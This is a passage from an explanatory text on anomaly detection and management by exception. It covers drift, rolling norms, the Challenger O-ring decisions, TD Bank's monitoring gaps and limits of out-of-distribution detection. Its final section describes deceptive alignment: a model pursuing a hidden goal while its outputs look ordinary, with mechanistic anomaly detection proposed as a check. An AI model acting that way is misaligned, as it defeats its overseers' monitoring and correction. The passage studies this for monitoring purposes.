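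In the end one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another pointed out that the incoming crews would see the silent aircraft better on their own displays. The group had not agreed on when to intervene, how many aircraft to take over or how much of each crew's freedom to remove, and its discussion had left it with no role.

### Too early or too late

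Dekker and Woods attribute the outcome to how these choices depend on each other, which they call a double bind. Early intervention is hard to justify because nobody yet knows which aircraft the problem will affect, so it has to be broad. That slows traffic, overloads the controller and annoys crews who see no reason for it. Later the controller knows more, but intervention is harder to carry out because there is time to instruct only a few aircraft, and the controller has to take detailed control of them while the situation is getting worse.

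An alarm that sounds at a threshold leaves the controller with the same problem. If the threshold is low, the alarm sounds before anyone can tell whether the crews need help, and if it is high, the situation has already gone wrong by the time it sounds. Dekker and Woods also doubt that controllers would learn from experience when to step in. After a narrow escape, controllers will tend to intervene earlier, but doing so removes the evidence of whether the intervention was necessary. As the interventions come to look pointless, controllers may start waiting longer again, until the next narrow escape.

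Dekker and Woods propose that the machine continuously report how hard it is working to keep things on target. A supervisor who sees the effort rising can ask about the cause and take over part of the work before the machine reaches its limit. In a bank, this might mean showing analysts the accounts whose scores have climbed for two weeks but are still below the threshold. Dekker and Woods did not test the proposal, which would reduce the work saved by management by exception because someone would have to read the reports in quiet periods too.

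The session shows that experienced people can understand the rules, have all the time they want and still find no acceptable moment to step in. Dekker and Woods's other invented incidents, with thunderstorms, turbulence and a loss of cabin pressure, produced the same dilemma, so it was not limited to a failed radio. But the session involved six people discussing a still picture, so it cannot show how often controllers would fail under free flight. Nor can it show whether a single controller with a live display would do better, since a group can argue over options that one person would settle in seconds. Dekker and Woods also claim that training would not remove the dilemma, but none of their participants had the chance to practise.

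Choosing between acting early and waiting for more evidence is easier with a single card payment, because a hold gives the bank time to check it and affects only one customer. The choice is harder when a fraud spreads. Suppose that a few stolen cards are used at the same online shop within an hour. Blocking every payment to the shop would stop thousands of honest purchases on weak evidence, but if the bank waits until the pattern is clear, much of the money may be gone.

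## What happens when the norm itself moves?

A norm estimated from past cases goes out of date when the cases change, a process known as drift. If an organisation doesn't update the norm, more and more ordinary cases fall outside it. If it keeps updating the norm from recent cases, the system can come to treat a slow deterioration as ordinary.

### Three kinds of drift

The mix of cases can change. Suppose the bank takes over a smaller bank with many student customers. Small late-night payments become more common, but each is as likely to be fraudulent as before. P(X), the distribution of the cases' features, has changed, but P(Y | X), the probability of fraud given those features, has not.

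The meaning of a case can also change, which researchers call concept drift. Transfers of 200 euros to a new payee may nearly always be honest until a gang starts asking its victims for exactly that amount. The transfers still look much the same, so P(X) barely moves, but P(Y | X) rises. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives a medical example in which new treatment guidelines alter the relationship between patients' data and their outcomes.

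Finally, the measurement can change. If a hospital's new analyser reads a blood value 5 per cent higher than the old one, every result rises even though no patient's health has changed. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists new batches of reagents, new analysers and new coding practices among the changes to watch for. The new notice format that disabled Banca d'Italia's model was also a change of this kind. In interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, people who work with clinical AI commonly reported trouble with drift.

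The right response depends on what caused the norm to move. A hospital can convert the new analyser's readings to the old scale and keep its norm, whereas a new kind of fraud calls for newly labelled cases. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues on models that fail to distinguish a change in the mix of patients from a change in how common a disease is. Correcting for the wrong change can make a model's probabilities less accurate.

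The lockdowns of spring 2020 brought all three kinds of drift within days. People who had always shopped in person began to order groceries online, so the mix of payments changed. A customer's first order from an online shop had been a mild sign of a stolen card, but now it often meant only that the local shop was closed. Demand forecasts also had a measurement problem, because shops estimate demand from sales, and a shop that has run out of flour records no flour sales however many customers want some. A norm estimated from the previous spring would have been wrong for both fraud detection and demand forecasting.

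The best figure for the value of updating during the pandemic comes from a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals, described in the same pathology review. A model that researchers updated after drift alarms outperformed one left unchanged by a reported 0.44 in AUROC, which would lift a model from chance level to 0.94. The gain is so large that the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

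### Fixed and rolling norms

If values follow a normal distribution, a fixed norm with limits three standard deviations from the mean flags about 27 of every 10,000 ordinary cases. If ordinary behaviour then moves up by two standard deviations, the same limits flag about 1,590. Nearly all of these flags have the same harmless cause, but analysts have to dismiss them one by one.

A rolling norm avoids this by following the data. A common version is the exponentially weighted average, in which the newest value xₜ has weight a and the previous norm has the rest:

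mₜ = (1 − a) mₜ₋₁ + a xₜ

The system compares each new value with the norm before updating it, so the gap is gₜ = xₜ − mₜ₋₁. Suppose the process deteriorates by d every period, and leave random variation aside for now. By the next period the value has risen by d, and the norm has risen by a times the old gap. The new gap is therefore

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ + d − a gₜ = (1 − a) gₜ + d.

The gap stops growing when a × g equals d, or g = d/a, because the norm then rises as fast as the process. If the process starts at the norm, the gap approaches d/a from below, so an alarm set at distance k never sounds if d is less than a × k.

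With a = 0.1 and an alarm at three standard deviations, any deterioration slower than 0.3 standard deviations per period goes unnoticed. The table shows a deterioration of 0.2 standard deviations per period, with distances in standard deviations from the starting norm.

| Period | Process | Rolling norm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
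| 50 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 |

After 100 periods the process has moved 20 standard deviations without being flagged. A fixed norm with the same limits would have flagged it by period 16.

Real data scatter around the process. If the standard deviation of that scatter is 1, a gap of 2 puts about one value in six over the limit, and somebody would probably notice. A slower deterioration of 0.05 per period is much harder to see, because the gap settles at 0.5 and the share of flagged values rises only from about 0.35 to 0.8 per cent. The process still moves 20 standard deviations, but takes 400 periods instead of 100.

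With a smaller weight, the system can detect slower deterioration. When a is 0.01, the drift of 0.2 in the table sets off the alarm in period 17. But the system also adjusts more slowly to legitimate changes. If a customer's spending jumps by six standard deviations after a pay rise and stays there, the system flags seven periods in a row when a is 0.1, and 69 when a is 0.01.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports related blind spots in software agents that use a learned model of their surroundings. A monitor measures the model's error in predicting the agent's next observation. Disturbances that swung evenly around zero never triggered it. In easily upset agents, some disturbances caused complete failure before any internal alarm. The paper concludes that such agents need an external monitor. The disturbances were artificial, and natural drift may behave differently.

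### Dismissed flags and relaxed thresholds

Analysts' decisions also move the norm. Suppose a supplier's invoice is 8 per cent above the usual amount, and the analyst dismisses the flag because the difference isn't worth a telephone call. The invoice enters the reference data as normal, and if the supplier keeps charging the new price, the norm soon rises to match it. The system then measures the next increase from that price. Five such increases raise the price by 47 per cent, although nobody decided that a rise of that size was acceptable.

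A firm could exclude all flagged cases when it updates the norm, including those its analysts dismissed. This keeps sudden changes out of the norm, but a customer who really has moved house will then trigger flags at the new address indefinitely. Slow deterioration still enters the norm because it triggers few flags.

A heavy workload can have the same effect. When the queue grows too long, a manager can raise the threshold, which is sensible if the extra flags are false alarms. But if they come from a real increase in fraud, the bank lets more fraud through just when there is more of it. A threshold set at a fixed percentile of the latest scores makes this adjustment automatically, because it rises with the scores.

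A falling referral rate is therefore hard to interpret. If referrals drop from 200 to 100 per 10,000 payments, fraud may have fallen, perhaps because the police caught a gang, or the norm may have widened. The bank can find out more by scoring this month's payments with last year's norm and threshold. If the old version also flags about 100, the payments have changed. If it still flags 200, the system has become more permissive, and analysts should look at some of the payments that only the old version flags.

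### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) describes how NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept damage to these rings, although neither had originally expected hot gas to touch them.

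| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas erodes a primary ring by 0.053 inches | The top-level review before the next flight hears nothing of it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted, because the calculated maximum is 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a test |
| January 1985 | Gas gets past primary rings in the coldest launch so far | "Acceptable" |
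| April 1985 | A primary ring erodes by 0.171 inches and never seals; the backup erodes too | NASA imposes a launch constraint, then waives it for six flights in a row |

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster project, told the Commission that the reviews asked whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". Earlier damage became the norm for judging later damage. The Commission found that NASA's tracking system kept following only anomalies "outside the data base" of earlier flights, so major problems dropped out of it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return seemed to show that the risk was lower than people had thought.

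The choice of reference data also hid the effect of cold. On the night before the launch, managers compared temperatures only for the flights with ring damage and saw no pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C). An analyst who studies only flagged cases can make the same mistake, because finding what makes them different requires comparing them with cleared cases.

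In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes what happened to the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly meet a departure from what they expected, judge it tolerable, and come to regard it as normal. She rejects the view that managers knowingly broke the rules. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, she explains why the warnings looked weaker at the time than they do in hindsight. Every shuttle flight had anomalies in many parts. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. They thought unprecedented damage was unlikely to recur, and when damage did recur, they took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

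Vaughan also explains that several layers of review did not help because senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information, so each review confirmed the judgement below it. She calls this structural secrecy, since the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was even though nobody was concealing it. She found the same pattern before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, when NASA had become used to insulating foam striking the craft.

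As with a rolling norm, each accepted case became part of the standard for the next. But the physical damage did not grow steadily, as d does in the calculation. The 1981 erosion remained the deepest found on a primary ring in that type of joint on any recovered booster. Damage became more frequent, and the arguments for accepting it stretched further. NASA's engineers could also see the damage and object to it, and some did. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers in July 1985 that they risked losing a flight. In a learned system, the normal range can widen in the same way without anyone having to argue for it.

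### Deliberate drift

An attacker can try to move a detector's norm on purpose. In 2009 Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues showed that this could be done gradually to a detector of unusual network traffic, until an attack fell within the norm. The method works because each step is too small to set off the alarm.

A later paper, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), found limits to such manipulation in tests on autoencoders that keep learning while they monitor industrial equipment. Gradual changes could hide some attacks, but in tests on artificial signals, larger attacks always set off an alert, either on the manipulated data or on clean data that the testers had set aside. A detector that has learned to accept an attack may no longer reconstruct ordinary behaviour well, which would trigger an alert on the clean data.

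A fraudster can also evade detection without moving the norm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes attacks that shift what a model learns from attacks that change the pattern of fraud but leave the inputs unchanged. The second kind is deliberate concept drift, and a monitor that tracks only the inputs cannot detect it.

### Frozen references and cumulative sums

The simplest safeguard against a rolling norm is to also keep a frozen copy. The system uses the rolling norm to select cases for referral today and the frozen copy to measure how far the process has moved since a known date. In the table above, the distance would be 20 standard deviations from the frozen copy, compared with 2 from the rolling norm. Comparison with the frozen copy cannot show whether the change was harmful, and it is a sound baseline only if the process was in order when the copy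 was made.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small persistent changes sooner. It adds up the amounts by which successive values exceed a fixed target μ, after subtracting a small allowance b:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − b)

The alarm sounds when S passes a limit h. With the usual settings of b = 0.5 and h = 5 standard deviations, the drift of 0.2 per period sets off the alarm in period 10, when the process has moved only two standard deviations. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites several uses of such charts to monitor clinical AI.

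CUSUM relies on random variation staying the same over time. In the experiments in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, prediction errors wandered even without drift, and CUSUM's false-positive rate was above 95 per cent. The target also has to stay fixed. If staff reset it to the current average after every alarm they consider harmless, it will follow the data as a rolling norm does.

### Tests for drift

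Two-sample tests compare a batch of recent cases with the reference data and ask whether both could come from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of a feature. The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, divides the feature's range into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of recent and reference cases in bin i. By convention, a value above 0.2 is an alarm.

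In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five detectors daily on census income data for a simulated month. When nothing had changed, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, and on 29 days with batches of 100. With batches of 250 or more, false alarms almost disappeared. When 50 cases are divided into ten bins, each bin holds only about five, so chance alone can greatly change the share of cases in each.

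Singh then gradually raised people's ages in the data by up to 20 years. The KS test detected up to 90 per cent of the days with drift, while a classifier built to distinguish recent cases from old ones detected at most 46 per cent. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the features together, raised few false alarms but detected almost none of the days with drift at its default settings.

The paper also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when many are run, greatly reduced false alarms but made the tests less sensitive. The detailed results do not support the first claim, because they show the same number of false alarms with and without the correction. A single test at the 5 per cent level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the supposedly uncorrected KS test averaged 0.4 or fewer, so it may already have included a correction. The finding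 about PSI and small batches does not depend on this.

### Do drift alarms predict worse performance?

Singh measured whether the detectors detected a change in the data, not whether the model had become worse. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) shows a case where the data shift but the old boundary between two classes still separates them, so retraining would be unnecessary. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) similarly criticizes ordinary shift tests for ignoring how much a shift affects performance.

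The opposite error, missing a change that harms the model, is more dangerous. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) used a survey of mental health among technology workers to fit equations for how each answer depends on others. They then strengthened or weakened chosen relationships, generated new data and tested a classifier on them. When the relationship between the answers and the outcome changed but the answers themselves did not, the classifier's precision fell, and three kinds of monitor that work without outcomes gave no reliable alarm. The data were simulated, but the failure follows from what these monitors measure, since a test of the distribution of the answers, P(X), cannot detect a change that leaves P(X) the same.

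Results on fraud data are less extreme. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed an isolation forest over four periods in which the inputs drifted but the relationship between features and fraud appeared stable. The unchanged model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and its AUPRC fell by 46 per cent. Retraining helped only a little, with a best F1 score of 0.22 in the last period. The sharpest drop came as the share of fraud fell from 3.49 to 3.13 per cent. That fall of about a tenth would lower precision by itself, but it is too small to explain most of the loss.

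Substitute measures of quality can also be misleading. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replayed completed sessions with two older language models, switching partway from starting fresh on each question to keeping the full conversation history. After the switch, two measures of quality rose while accuracy fell. In a longer test, the consistency of one model's answers dropped from 0.79 to 0.64, but long after the model had lost most of its accuracy.

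Classification accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a drift detector. In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026), researchers rebuilt a classifier each time a detector raised an alarm. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed changes, but also with more false alarms. A detector that constantly triggers rebuilding can therefore score well. In management by exception, each of those alarms would take somebody's time and create another chance for errors to enter the norm.

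Comparing predictions with outcomes avoids these problems where outcomes arrive quickly, as a shop's sales figures do within days. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasts that combines several detectors, detected 97.8 per cent of drifts, after 4.2 days on average. Mild drift raised the forecast error from 4.8 to 12.6 per cent of demand, and automatic correction reduced it to 6.9 per cent. Severe drift raised the error to 21.7 per cent, and correction reduced it only to 9.8 per cent because there was too little relevant history to learn from. The system refers such cases to a person.

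Fraud teams may wait months for outcomes, if they get them at all. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that checks based on known outcomes suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring. Until the outcomes arrive, analysts have reason to investigate a drift alarm, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Approving and restoring norms

No automatic test separates good changes from bad ones, so a person can approve each new norm before it takes effect. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability* recommends that hospitals lock each released version, keep a record of the data behind it, and reassess its performance whenever they retrain the model or change a threshold. The same applies when a supplier replaces the model behind an AI agent.

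If the approver sees the new norm only beside last month's, the difference will nearly always look small, so changes can add up unnoticed, as they can with a rolling norm. A better file would include the first approved version, a set of confirmed frauds that every version has to flag, and a list of recent cases that the old norm referred and the new one would clear. If that list has 30 payments and analysts confirmed three of them as fraud, the approver can decide whether 30 fewer referrals would justify missing three frauds.

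Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, propose that a system gain wider authority only when every safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named person responsible for escalation. Their argument is conceptual, and the Challenger case shows that a named person is not enough. Mulloy, who was responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly, had both imposed the launch constraint and held the authority to waive it. A bank would do better to assign the approval to someone whose targets do not depend on a short queue.

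Earlier decisions to accept an anomaly as normal need review too. After the Columbia accident, NASA set up an engineering centre to re-examine recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle programme. Vaughan doubted whether the centre would have enough power to overturn long-established judgements while the pressure to keep flying remained.

An organisation that keeps old versions of the norm can restore one when an update goes wrong. This works well after a sudden error, such as a faulty data feed corrupting last night's update. It is less useful after slow drift, because last month's version is nearly as bad as today's and it is hard to tell which version was the last sound one. An older norm may also send analysts a large number of flags for legitimate changes. Restoring an old version does not recall the payments that the faulty one cleared,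 so the bank has to score those again and decide which to investigate.

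## Which failures look normal?

No analyst reviews a harmful case if its score is ordinary. A harmful case can get an ordinary score when deterioration is slow and the normal range, which is recalculated from recent data, shifts along with it. It can also happen in five other ways, each with a different remedy. Statistical theory limits how much a better detector could help with any of them.

### A fault that was already common

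Suppose a health insurer pays 40 euros for a short consultation and 60 euros for a long one. Its reference data contains 1,000 claims, including 300 short consultations that clinics billed as long. The insurer's detector scores each new claim by its distance to the tenth closest past claim, so a higher score means a more unusual claim. The next wrongly billed consultation matches at least 300 earlier claims exactly, so it scores zero, the lowest score possible. A correct claim of 47 euros for a service that few clinics offer scores higher.

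The mistyped cleaning invoice passed because it widened the range, and a robust estimate fixed that. Removing extreme values doesn't help with the insurer's claims, because 60 euros is one of the two most common amounts. Collecting more data doesn't help either, since a million claims from the same clinics would contain about 300,000 wrong ones. The insurer needs evidence from outside the billing data, such as the clinics' appointment diaries.

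### Harm in something the data leave out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small neural network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then gave it pictures of dogs. They scored each picture by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its features lie from the centre of a known class, allowing for how the features usually vary together. This score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network did not need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs to separate cats from vehicles, so the dogs' features were close to those of cats.

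A bank transfer can look normal even when the customer is sending money on a scammer's instructions. The customer uses their own phone, passes the security check and sends an amount within their usual range. The bank has no record of the conversation that led to the transfer, and no method of scoring its existing data can recover that information. It would have to collect new data, such as whether the customer was on a call while using the banking app.

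### Ordinary values in a harmful combination

The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024) describes a group that claimed to trade in diamonds, gold and jewellery. Between March 2021 and March 2023, the group moved about $123 million through TD Bank, using accounts in the names of at least five shell companies. If there were five, that averages about $1 million per company per month, which a real wholesale jeweller might well turn over.

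The document doesn't list individual payments, so it is unclear how ordinary each account looked on its own. The companies looked suspicious as a group because the same people had signing authority over their accounts. The bank had known about this link since it opened the accounts, but it filed no report on the group until the police alerted it in April 2022, after almost 120 million dollars had gone through the accounts.

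A model that scores one account at a time cannot find such a pattern, because no single account contains it. Scoring every possible group isn't practical, since a thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs and more than eight trillion groups of five. Someone has to decide which links to follow, such as shared signatories, addresses or devices. Sequences of events raise the same difficulty. A password reset, a new payee and a large transfer are each routine, but all three within ten minutes may be a theft.

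### A fault that the whole peer group shares

A chain has 40 shops, each of which takes between 99,000 and 101,000 euros a month. Head office flags any shop that is far from the median of all 40, measuring the distance in MADs. Then a software update makes every till omit a fifth of its sales. Each shop's reported takings fall to 0.8 times the true figure x, and so do the median m and the MAD. The score does not change:

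(0.8x − 0.8m) / (0.8 × MAD) = (x − m) / MAD

The result is worse if only 24 shops install the update, because the median then lies among the faulty figures, at about 80,000 euros, and the system flags the 16 shops that are reporting correctly.

Comparing each shop with its own past would reveal this fault in the first month, because takings would suddenly drop by 20 per cent. But in a recession that comparison would flag every shop, which may be why head office chose the peer comparison. If the tills had omitted a fifth of sales from the day they were installed, neither comparison would reveal the fault. Head office would need an independent figure, such as card receipts and cash counts.

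### Cases that nobody scores

American banks have to look for signs of money laundering. Large banks such as TD Bank do this with software that checks transactions against rules, known as scenarios, and alerts analysts to those that match. According to the charging document, from about 2011 TD Bank's software did not check domestic automated clearing house (ACH) transfers, the electronic payments through which many Americans receive wages and pay bills. It also left out most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank, and many other types of transaction.

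Between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024, the software missed 92 per cent of transactions by number and 74 per cent by value. It missed more than 14.6 billion transactions, worth over 18.3 trillion dollars, some lower-risk and some higher-risk. In its summary of the case, the U.S. Department of Justice calls the exclusions intentional.

This was a failure of scope. A perfect detector connected to the same 8 per cent of transactions would also have missed the rest. The bank had no learned norm that could have gone wrong, because its scenarios were fixed rules and none of them monitored changes in a particular customer's behaviour.

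A transaction type can formally be within the scope of monitoring and still escape detection, as happened with the payment service Zelle at TD Bank. The bank began offering Zelle in April 2017 but did not screen any Zelle payments until March 2020. In August 2020 it added Zelle to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These flagged personal customers who received more than 10,000 dollars or sent more than 9,000 dollars within five days, but Zelle capped personal activity at 10,000 dollars in any 30 days. To trigger an alert, a customer would have had to use more than 90 percent of the monthly limit in five days.

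The bank could have found the gap on any day by comparing the number of transactions in its ledger with the number its software scored. But people at the bank already knew about it. In 2012 the bank raised its own risk rating for ACH transfers to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed scenarios to cover these transfers, but an executive rejected the proposal. The prosecutors attribute much of the programme's weakness to a rule that budgets should not grow from year to year.

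### Likely is not the same as normal

Better detectors could help with some of the other four kinds of failure, but they have limits. Many detectors estimate how densely past cases cluster around each possible value, and flag cases where that density is low. This works badly when a case has many features.

If 100 independent features each follow a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where every feature is exactly average. A real case typically lies about ten standard deviations from that point, because small departures in 100 features combine to a distance of √100. The density there is lower by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A fraudster who made up a customer entirely from averages would therefore get the best possible score from a detector based on density, although practically no real customer looks like that.

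Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found a related failure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to their training pictures. The models seemed to have captured low-level statistics instead of what the pictures showed. For one family of models, the researchers showed that the problem would persist whatever values training gave the parameters. They noted that such models could still detect unfamiliar pictures with a different score or different training, so the result counts only against using raw likelihood as the score.

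One might hope that a perfect estimate of the density would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that it would not, because density depends on how the data are written down. They start from the principle that a case should not become anomalous merely because someone records the same information in another form. Density violates this principle. If a bank records f(x) instead of x, where f is reversible, the density of the recorded value is

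p(x) / |f′(x)|,

so it falls where f spreads cases apart and rises where f squeezes them together.

Suppose x is the share of a credit limit that a customer uses, and its probability density is 2x between 0 and 1. The bank could record x, x² or x⁴, and could convert any of them into the others without losing information.

| What the bank records | Density at 10% use | Density at 90% use | Which customer looks more unusual |
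|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | The one using 10% |
| x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | The one using 90% |

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak assumptions, a conversion like the one in the second row exists for data with any number of features. They also show how to build a conversion that gives each case any chosen density. Density-based detectors may still work in practice if a sensible choice of features puts the harmful cases where density is low. Detection then depends partly on the choice of features, and the assumption behind that choice should be stated.

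Zhang and Wischik defend a likelihood ratio in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. It divides the density of a case among anomalies by its density among ordinary cases. If fraudsters' credit use is spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, the ratio is 5 for the customer using 10 per cent and 0.56 for the one using 90 per cent. Each customer's ratio is the same in all three rows because f′(x) cancels out. The ratio avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection, but the bank has to specify in advance how fraud cases are distributed.

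### When can a system learn to detect the unfamiliar?

Suppose ordinary payments are spread evenly between 0 and 100 euros. In one town, all frauds are under 10 euros, and in another they are all over 90. The best rule differs between the towns, but their ordinary payments are identical. A system that learns only from ordinary payments therefore has to use the same rule in both towns, and that rule cannot be the best one for each. Collecting more ordinary payments would not help, because they don't show which town the system is in.

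*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) treats such problems in general. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising data from a different source than the training data, such as pictures of a kind of object that a classifier has never seen. Like earlier work by Fang and colleagues (2022), the paper examines when a method can come close to the best possible performance, given enough training data. It derives a condition that must hold for this to be possible, proves that it is impossible in several settings, and identifies practical settings in which it is possible. In the example, a rule that learned the ordinary range could succeed if all frauds were over 200 euros.

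Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are less pessimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data is enough for every problem in a class, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount needed can vary by problem. Several negative results become positive under the non-uniform standard, which is weaker. This helps a bank only a little, because it may not know how much data its own problem needs.

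### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues used the dog pictures to argue more broadly that detectors based on a classifier's features or confidence don't test whether a case comes from a different source than the training data. Feature-based detectors measure how far the case lies from the training cases, and confidence-based detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to apply. A classifier can confidently label a dog "cat" and be undecided about an ordinary photograph with two objects in it.

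In tests of 14 image models, with thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures, confidence-based methods also accepted an average of more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another did worse, accepting over 90 per cent of examples from two other datasets.

To find out how much of the error a better method could remove, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, using an existing model's features. This gave the detector information that it would never have in use. Even with features from the largest model, trained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult test was more than five percentage points below perfect, because the features of the two groups overlapped. They also selected the features that best exposed one unfamiliar dataset. This raised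 the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but features chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others.

Their criticism also covers density models. In one example, familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model that fits the familiar values perfectly flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 0.85. Flagging the largest values instead gives 0.92 because unfamiliar values tend to be higher, but choosing this detector again requires knowing that in advance.

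Adding a category for "anything else" can help a model recognise unfamiliar cases, but it may miss those that resemble a known category. Researchers trained a network on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Labelled frauds probably have the same limitation. They help a bank find similar frauds but may do little to detect a novel failure, a harmful case of a kind that the reference data do not contain or do not mark as harmful.

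One reply is that some of the poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a dataset whose supposedly unfamiliar pictures included a class the model had been trained on. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, and finds the same kind of gap between ordinary detectors and those with access to unfamiliar data.

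Another reply is that better training can help. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied single-domain models using eight image collections. A new training method cut the share of accepted pictures from other domains from 26 to 14 per cent with a standard network and a Mahalanobis-type score. But the paper calls unfamiliar classes from within the same domain a largely unsolved problem. The teacher model used in training accepted 1 per cent of pictures from other domains but 81 per cent of pictures of unfamiliar classes from its own. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer test built from within a standard image collection, every conventional classifier tested also accepted most of the unfamiliar pictures.

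The evidence supports Li and colleagues most strongly for unfamiliar cases that resemble familiar ones. It comes mainly from image classifiers, and Li and colleagues narrowed their title to supervised classifiers in the conference proceedings version. Many payment systems don't use a classifier's features at all. Even a perfect answer to the question Li and colleagues prefer, whether a case comes from a different distribution, would not be enough for management by exception. A payment from a new kind of customer comes from a different distribution but may not need review, while a familiar kind of fraud does.

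### Choosing what to look for

A bank could measure more features in the hope that any harm will show up in one of them, but *No Free Lunch* (2023) argues that each added attribute makes the detector less sensitive to anomalies in the others. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives the example of bird pictures in which the anomaly is a very long beak. If the representation also captures colour, posture and background, ordinary variation in those features can hide the beak. In a simplified setting with normal distributions, the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of attributes.

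A detector that combines many features can miss a large deviation in one of them. Suppose a detector adds up the squared deviations of independent, normally distributed features, and its threshold is set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary cases. If harmful cases are off by five standard deviations in just one feature, the detector catches 99 per cent of them when it uses only that feature, about 26 per cent when it uses 100 features, and less than 2 per cent when it uses 10,000.

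A detector that flags the largest single deviation, with the same false-alarm rate, copes much better with that failure. It does worse when the harm is spread thinly:

| What is wrong with the case | Caught by the sum of squares | Caught by the largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One of 100 features is off by 5 standard deviations | 26% | 87% |
| All 100 features are off by 0.5 standard deviations | 26% | 3.5% |

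No detector is sensitive to every departure, so choosing a detector means choosing which failures to look for. A bank that picks the detector that did best on a public benchmark is relying on the benchmark's choice of anomalies. It would do better to list the failures it fears most, construct examples of each, and check which examples the detector flags. Running both detectors in the table would cover both failures, but if they rarely flagged the same ordinary cases, it would nearly double the false alarms at the same thresholds.

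### Normal outputs for abnormal reasons

When the monitored system is itself a neural network, a monitor can also look for anomalies in its internal computation. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a model produced an output for the usual reasons. *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (2023) explains that such checks are needed because a model's inputs, its outputs and the relation between them can all look ordinary while the model pursues a hidden goal.

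*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the idea with a small circuit that takes three numbers, a, b and c. It outputs 1 if b is at least as large as both others, which happens about a third of the time, or if a equals c, which almost never happens. Both conditions give the same output, so only the circuit's internal computation can show which one was met.

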